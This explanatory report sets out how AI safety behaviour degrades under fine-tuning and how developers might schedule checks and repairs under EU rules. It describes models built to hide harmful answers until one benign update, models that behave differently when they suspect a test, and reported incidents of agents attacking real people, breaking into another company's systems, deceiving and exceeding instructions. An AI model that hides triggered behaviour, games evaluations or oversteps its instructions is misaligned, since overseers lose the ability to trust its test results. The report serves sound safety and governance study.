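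The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same function. Take a tiny network with two weights that multiplies its input by both:

f(x) = w₂w₁x

The output equals the input if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and also if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by testing them on different inputs.

Suppose we train each version for one step on a harmless example, in which an input of 1 should give 1.1. The error is ½(f(1) − 1.1)² and the step size is 0.1. The slope of the error with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the large weight in the second version causes a large change in the small one.

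| | Weights before | Output for 1 | Weights after | Output for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Second version | 10 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The first version moved slightly towards the target, while the second overshot it and doubled its output. They computed the same function but had different gradients, and training depends on the gradients.

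Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix. A and its inverse cancel when the network computes an answer, but not in the gradient. If the network has enough spare weights, some choice of A will make it give a particular forbidden answer after one update on a particular dataset. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden this way may grow in proportion to the network's spare weights.

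The researchers then tested whether language models could be this fragile. They made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B and compared them with the ordinary ones. They updated each model once on 32 harmless examples. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench for four choices of those examples.

| Model | Before | Alpaca, examples used in building the fragile models | Alpaca, other examples | Dolly | Maths |
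|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 4.6% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 77.7% | 7.7% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 14.8% | 19.1% | 14.9% | 21.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral, fragile | 5.2% | 95.6% | 76.8% | 92.0% | 14.7% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral gave about a third as many harmful answers as the ordinary one, so a developer choosing between them on this test would have picked the fragile model. On two other sets of harmful prompts, both fragile models gave mostly safe answers before the update and harmful answers about half the time after it. A separate experiment found a similar effect on honesty. After one update, the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9 to 6.2 per cent because it began to give false answers.

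The researchers built these models to fail, so the results show that such fragility is possible but not how common it is. The ordinary models in the same table give reason to doubt that it is common, since one update barely changed Llama and changed Mistral by less than seven points. Bakman and colleagues call it an open question whether extreme fragility arises naturally, though they think milder forms, which need several updates to appear, may do so.

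Some evidence supports a milder form. In the relearning experiment by Huang and colleagues, models with nearly the same safety score responded at different speeds to the same further training, although nobody had designed them to hide anything.

The tested models also differ from those in the proof, which answer identically. The fragile and ordinary language models only had broadly similar scores, so a more thorough test might have distinguished them. Bakman and colleagues reply that anyone building a fragile model could train it to pass whatever fixed test the evaluator uses. This is convincing when the test is public and the supplier is dishonest. It is less convincing if the evaluator keeps the prompts secret, and it hardly applies to a developer checking an honestly trained model.

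The experiment supporting their claim that the problem grows with model size used one Llama model and varied the size of its LoRA correction. As the correction grew, the number of random sequences that could stay hidden in the model until after an update rose roughly in proportion. This fits the second theorem, but the experiment didn't compare small and large models.

The theorem weakens premise 4 less than it might appear to, because a developer can still measure how a model behaves now. But the theorem means that this measurement does not carry over to the next version, however harmless the data in between. The developer should therefore test the updated model itself.

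A company that releases a model for others to fine-tune cannot test every later version. Before release, however, it can fine-tune a copy on the kind of data customers are likely to use, test the result and then discard it.

Trial updates provide evidence about a model's safeguards but don't guarantee that they will hold. Training the fragile Llama on maths examples raised its attack success rate only to 7.7 per cent, while ordinary instructions raised it above 90, so a trial with the maths examples alone would have revealed little. The size of the update also mattered. When the researchers tried to build fragile models that would respond to a step one tenth as large, the models either failed the first test or barely changed after the update. A useful set of trials would therefore vary both the data and the training settings.

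### Models that suspect a test

Measuring a catalyst's product does not change how much feed the catalyst converts, but recent language models often recognise that they may be in a test, and this can change their behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the changes came faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The news report also mentions an OpenAI experiment in which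 AI agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

In its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acted on a suspicion that it was being tested, rather than only considering the possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises this report. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's suspicion was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models.

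As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the other test results for the model's suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

An earlier experiment on OpenAI's reasoning models did measure the effect. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a digest of new research, reports that when researchers edited the models' written reasoning to remove any sign that they recognised a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Adding such signs lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. If these rates carried over to ordinary use, a test that the model recognised would have missed nearly half of the misbehaviour.

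In the same experiment, the models mentioned being tested more often after the researchers trained them to stop behaving covertly. The rate rose from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini and from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3. Safety training can therefore make a model better at recognising tests as well as safer. Some of the improvement in a repaired model's score may come from this better recognition.

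Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studied a cybersecurity test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real.

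These findings come mainly from tests of powerful models working as agents. The experiments on benign fine-tuning used much smaller models and plain questions, and it is unknown whether suspecting a test affected those models' refusals. A developer can reduce the risk by writing test prompts that resemble real requests, since a bare list of crimes is easy to recognise as a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers also need access to a model's internals, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. But internal measurements have weaknesses too. The movement of the refusal direction did not show which of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral models were safe.

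### What a re-check should contain

A small set of tests can catch most of the failures that researchers have reported after fine-tuning, but no single score can show that safeguards have held.

| Test | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| General harmful requests, some of them disguised | A broad loss of refusals |
| Harmful requests from the model's new field | Damage that general requests miss, such as the biased lending decisions of the credit assistant |
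| Harmless requests that look harmful, both general and from the new field | A model that passes the first two tests by refusing too much |
| Tests of the new skill | A repair that has removed what the fine-tuning added |

The second row is easy to neglect because public test sets seldom cover a company's own field. Chhabra and colleagues found that a model can be weak there even if it does well on general requests. A bank or hospital will probably have to write some of the prompts for this row itself. For the third row, it could pair each of those prompts with a harmless question in similar words, as *XSTest* does.

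The developer should run every test on the model both before and after the update, and compare the results by subject, because an average can hide both improvements and losses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's general safety results as broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and separately reports that it rarely refused harmless requests. In longer conversations, however, the new model was safer than its predecessor on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations.

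Using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 5 of 240 prompts and the new one to 14, with 4 prompts in common. The new model then does worse on 10 prompts and better on 1. If the update had no real effect, each of these 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2 per cent of the time. An analysis that ignored the pairing would put the chance at around 3 per cent.

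The judge, the sampling settings and any hidden instructions to the model also have to stay the same, or a change in the test could look like a change in the model. Ulurmak and Kurban call for evaluations that keep these versions fixed. If the developer later switches to a better judge, the old scores are no longer comparable with the new ones. Keeping old answers and checkpoints lets the new judge score both versions of the model.

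A check should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version. If each round of fine-tuning raises the attack success rate by one percentage point, a test with 240 prompts will probably miss every increase between consecutive versions. After five rounds, the same test has a good chance of detecting the rise from 2 to 7 per cent between the original model and the latest version.

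## When to check a model and when to repair it

Premise 5 is that the rate of loss is predictable enough to schedule repairs. When this is true of a catalyst, an engineer can calculate the best time to regenerate it. The calculation also shows what a developer would need to know to do the same for a model.

### The best interval for a plant

Suppose a catalyst's activity falls as exp(−kt), each regeneration brings it back to 1, and the plant produces nothing for a period d while it regenerates. If the operator runs the catalyst for a time T between regenerations, a full cycle lasts T + d. Average output over the cycle, as a fraction of what a fresh catalyst would produce, is

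A(T) = (1 − exp(−kT)) / (k(T + d))

Short runs waste time on shutdowns, while long runs leave the plant working with a weak catalyst. Average output is greatest where the slope of A is zero, which gives

exp(kT) = 1 + k(T + d)

For k = 0.05 a month and d = 1 month, both sides equal 1.35 when T is about 6 months. By then activity has fallen to exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent. Average output over the cycle is also 74 per cent, because the best time to stop is when the catalyst no longer produces more than the cycle's average.

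When kT is small, the rule simplifies to T ≈ √(2d/k), so a catalyst that decays four times as fast needs regenerating about twice as often. An engineer can set a good schedule with only a rough estimate of k, because with the numbers above, regenerating every 3 months or every 12 months would lower average output only from 74 to about 70 per cent.

### Why the rule does not carry over

The plant's best run ends at 74 per cent activity. If a model started with an attack success rate of 2 per cent and fell to 74 per cent activity on the same scale, it would give harmful answers to about 27 per cent of harmful requests. The plant can accept its loss because it can make up June's lost production in July, but a developer can't make up for a serious safeguard failure later. If a month of service earns €100,000 and one serious failure costs €5 million, a 2 per cent chance of failure that month is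 enough to cancel the expected earnings.

Downtime also differs, because a developer can repair a copy of the model while an earlier version stays in service, so d is close to zero. With d = 0, the equation's only solution is T = 0, which means repairing the model all the time. That would be bad advice, because downtime is the only drawback of repair that the equation includes. It leaves out the computing, the harmless requests that a repaired model may start to refuse, and the weaker results that Zhang and colleagues found after repeated repairs.

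Finally, the developer has no reliable value for k, because the loss of safety varies too much with the data and the order of training. Models trained with SafeAnchor came closest to a steady rate of loss, but only in one sequence of domains.

Other maintenance rules do put a price on failure. In *Optimal maintenance schedule for a wind turbine with aging components* (2020), the total to be minimised includes the cost of a breakdown if a part fails before its planned service. A similar rule for models starts from a floor, the lowest level of safety behaviour that the developer will accept. Let λ be the number of times a month that the model falls below the floor, h the cost of the harm done in each month it spends there, and c the cost of a check. If these breaches are rare and happen at random times, each one lasts on average for half the interval T before a check finds it. The average monthly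 cost is then

c/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / λh)

If a check costs €5,000, breaches happen 0.2 times a month and an undetected breach does €500,000 of harm a month, the best interval between checks is about ten days. This assumes that breaches happen at random times, but damage from fine-tuning can reach users only when the developer deploys new weights. If that happens once a month, checks ten and twenty days later test the same weights again. The developer would do better to check each new version just before deploying it.

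### Four policies compared

A developer could follow any of these policies:

1. Repair at fixed dates, whatever state the model is in.
2. Check at fixed dates, and repair the model if it fails.
3. Check after every update, and release only a version that passes.
4. Track a score while the model is in service, and repair the model when the score crosses a threshold.

An invented example shows how much they differ. A developer updates a model at the start of every month, and each update has a 20 per cent chance of pushing it below the floor. The model then stays there until the developer repairs it. Checks are always accurate, and repairs always work.

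If the developer checks at the end of each quarter, the chance that the model is below the floor is 0.20 in the first month, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in the second and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 in the third. On average, the model is below the floor for about 1.05 months, or 32 days, each quarter. The table compares the policies, leaving out the extra test that should follow each repair.

| Policy | Checks a year | Repairs a year | Days below the floor per quarter |
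|---|---|---|---|
| Repair every quarter | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| Check every quarter | 4 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Check every update before release | 12 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Repair at a threshold, reached seven days after a breach | Continuous | 2.4 | 4 |

Repairing every quarter without checking leaves the model below the floor for as long as checking every quarter, and about half of the repairs are unnecessary. Unnecessary repairs can also do harm, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

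The timing of checks matters more than their number. In the example, a developer who ran the same 12 checks a year at the end of each month, rather than before each release, would still leave the model below the floor for about 18 days a quarter. A more accurate test would not reduce that time, because the example already assumes a perfect one.

The seven days in the last row have a real precedent. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks, added more monitoring of its AI agents, and isolated its testing environments better. An event triggered this repair, and the changes Fortune describes were to the systems around the models.

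Real checks miss some breaches. Suppose each check catches 80 per cent. If the misses are random, the next month's check will probably catch what this one missed, and a developer who checks every update leaves the model below the floor about 5 per cent of the time. But a test may miss the same kind of failure every time, as a test in English would miss a problem that appears only in Korean. Each update then has a 4 per cent chance (20 per cent of 20 per cent) of causing damage that the test will never find. Unless ordinary repairs happen to fix it, the model has a 39 per cent chance of having such a fault after a year.

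### Where to set the threshold

The threshold for starting a repair has to be some distance above the floor. SafeAnchor, for example, starts a repair when the refusal rate falls more than 5 per cent below its original level.

Suppose a developer's limit is an attack success rate of 6 per cent, and it repairs the model if at least 10 of 240 test prompts (just over 4 per cent) draw harmful answers. A model whose true rate is 2 per cent will fail this test about 2.4 per cent of the time. With 12 updates a year, the developer has about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. A model whose true rate is at the 6 per cent limit will pass about 8.5 per cent of the time.

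Lowering the threshold would catch more bad models but cause more false alarms. The response to a failed test that takes the least work is therefore to test again with new prompts while keeping the previous version in service. A plant with one reactor can't go back to last month's catalyst while it investigates the current one.

### Checks on a model that has not changed

A scheduled check of a frozen model can show whether new attacks or new uses have made it less safe, though there will be no new damage from fine-tuning to find. A better test may also reveal a fault that was there from the start, such as the Korean problem in the example above.

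Fixed dates are useful for these checks because a developer knows when each update happens but may not know when someone finds a new attack. The right interval depends on how quickly attackers, customers and testers learn, so a decay curve for the model would not help set it. Each check has to include new attacks, new uses or a new method, because repeating last year's test on the same weights would achieve little.

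Some product changes also call for a check even though the weights stay the same. A model that could only answer questions becomes more dangerous if the developer lets it run programs or send emails. The same goes for longer reasoning time, new instructions from the developer, or a weaker filter on its answers. In the third policy, "update" should therefore mean any change that could affect what the model does for users.

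A developer who finds a problem may need time to fix it. The optimal policy in *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems* (2023) is to slow a machine down when it is close to failure and speed it up when planned maintenance is near. For a model, the nearest equivalent to slowing down is to restrict who can use it, or for what. This exposes fewer people to the fault but doesn't repair the model's weights, whereas slowing a machine reduces its wear.

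### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

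Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The text on repeated evaluation is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part about systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code make these commitments:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a trigger point that the company has chosen, such as an amount of time or training | A lighter evaluation, which may be automated |
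| The company makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable | A full risk assessment and an updated report before it releases the change |
| A serious incident, a new use or a better test materially undermines that case | A full risk assessment and an updated report within a reasonable time |
| Six months pass, for its most capable models | An updated report, with some exceptions |
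| Twelve months pass | A review of its own safety framework |

The Code therefore combines checks before release, at fixed dates and after incidents. None of these checks automatically leads to a repair. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

The six-month report is not required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. This is consistent with the fact that frozen weights don't decay. A new attack or a better test can still require an update in the meantime.

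The Code is weaker on small updates. It requires a full assessment before release only if the change is material, but fine-tuning can do serious damage that doesn't show in the model's other work. The lighter evaluations could find such damage, but each company chooses its own trigger points for them. It has to justify its choice, but the Code's list of possible triggers doesn't include every update.

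The Code also covers few developers. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute page. Most of the fine-tuning experiments use models too small for those rules to apply. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

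### What OpenAI does

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows the Code. It covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It does not cover biased lending decisions, the main fault in the credit assistant described earlier.

Some of OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's. Signatories of the Code commit to lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points, but OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them, and that the trigger points "may include" the release of an updated model. For the six-month report, the Code makes an exception for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged, while OpenAI mentions only capabilities. This matters because a model that stops refusing harmful requests may have the same capabilities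 as before. OpenAI separately promises an update if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, which should cover a loss of refusals that someone has noticed.

OpenAI's practice seems stricter than this wording. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It also runs regression tests, in which it tries old attacks on the new model to see whether any work again. These tests suit damage from fine-tuning well because they can reveal the return of faults the company had already fixed, but they can't find a fault that nobody has seen before.

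Checking before internal use is a sensible extension of the third policy, because employees and automated research systems may use a model for weeks before the public does, and a fault can do harm in that time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would then have to stop at intervals for a check. These are early guidelines, and OpenAI is still working on a framework to put them into practice.

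Frequent updates are one reason to automate tests. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed evaluations that could keep up. A developer who updates a model every week can't wait a month for human testers each time. Quick automated tests can cover every update, and slower expert testing can be reserved for larger changes and updates that do badly on the automated tests.

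Tests have stopped at least one major release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

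The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of a failed check, which the third policy depends on. It is not an example of safety behaviour lost through benign fine-tuning. OpenAI has not said that an earlier version was safe and became less so in later training, and the faults concern deception and overstepping instructions, which refusal tests would not measure. Unlike a repair schedule, which helps only with faults that develop at a known rate, a check before release is useful whatever caused the fault.

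### Models that customers fine-tune on a company's servers

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads data, the company trains the model on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to the fine-tuned model. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe by fine-tuning it this way on ordinary data, so withholding the weights does not by itself protect a model's safeguards.

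The company can test each customer's model before putting it into service, test it again when someone discovers a new attack, and switch it off if it fails. It would be sensible for the company to run the general tests and the customer to supply tests for its own field.

Legal responsibility is less clear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the AI Act, address fine-tuning of this kind in a footnote. The footnote states that whether the original company or the customer counts as modifying the model depends on the case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor. This points towards the company that runs the service. If that company is modifying the model, the fine-tuned version counts as part of the original model's life, and for a model with systemic risk the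 company's duty to assess and reduce that risk continues.

### Who can act when others modify open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and fine-tune them. The developer may never hear of the new version and can't repair or recall copies on other people's computers. The Code's option of withdrawing or recalling a model therefore works much better for a model on the developer's own servers. After publishing the weights, the developer can offer a better version or a reusable repair, such as a safety adapter, but can't make anyone use it.

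Whoever fine-tunes the model is in the best position to act, because they have both the old and the new weights, know what data they used, and can test the result before anyone else sees it. But under the Commission's guidelines, they usually don't take on a model provider's duties, which apply only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

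Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this limit. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a hospital fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the data. The hospital trains on 7.5 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original amount. It would need more than 400,000 times as many tokens to reach the limit. Yet in experiments, fine-tuning on this scale has removed a large part of a model's safety behaviour.

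*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) objects that thresholds based on computation miss small amounts of fine-tuning done to remove safeguards, and that a developer could stop just below the limit. The alternatives have problems too. Company size is a poor guide to risk. A rule for particular kinds of modification may be too strict, and people could avoid it by using a new technique. A rule based on the model's behaviour after fine-tuning would fit the problem better, but somebody would have to run the tests, including on thousands of harmless hobby projects.

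The European Commission's documents leave some doubt about whether someone who makes a model much more dangerous with little computation becomes a provider. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, so a significant change in systemic risk might be enough even if the modification fell below that figure. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and expects that it may change.

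The original developer keeps part of the responsibility for smaller modifications. The Commission justifies the one-third criterion partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must still follow the safety rules, and under the Code, its safeguards should withstand deliberate fine-tuning attacks. Trial updates before release matter more when the weights are published, because the developer can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded.

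A company that builds a product on a modified model can also test it, and may have duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems. If a version fails, the company can refuse to use it, go back to the original weights, or put a filter around the model. Websites that host models could test uploads or remove dangerous ones, although the Commission treats the developer who uploads a model, not the website, as its provider. For most small open models, then, the people who fine-tune or use them largely decide for themselves whether to check the safeguards after fine-tuning.
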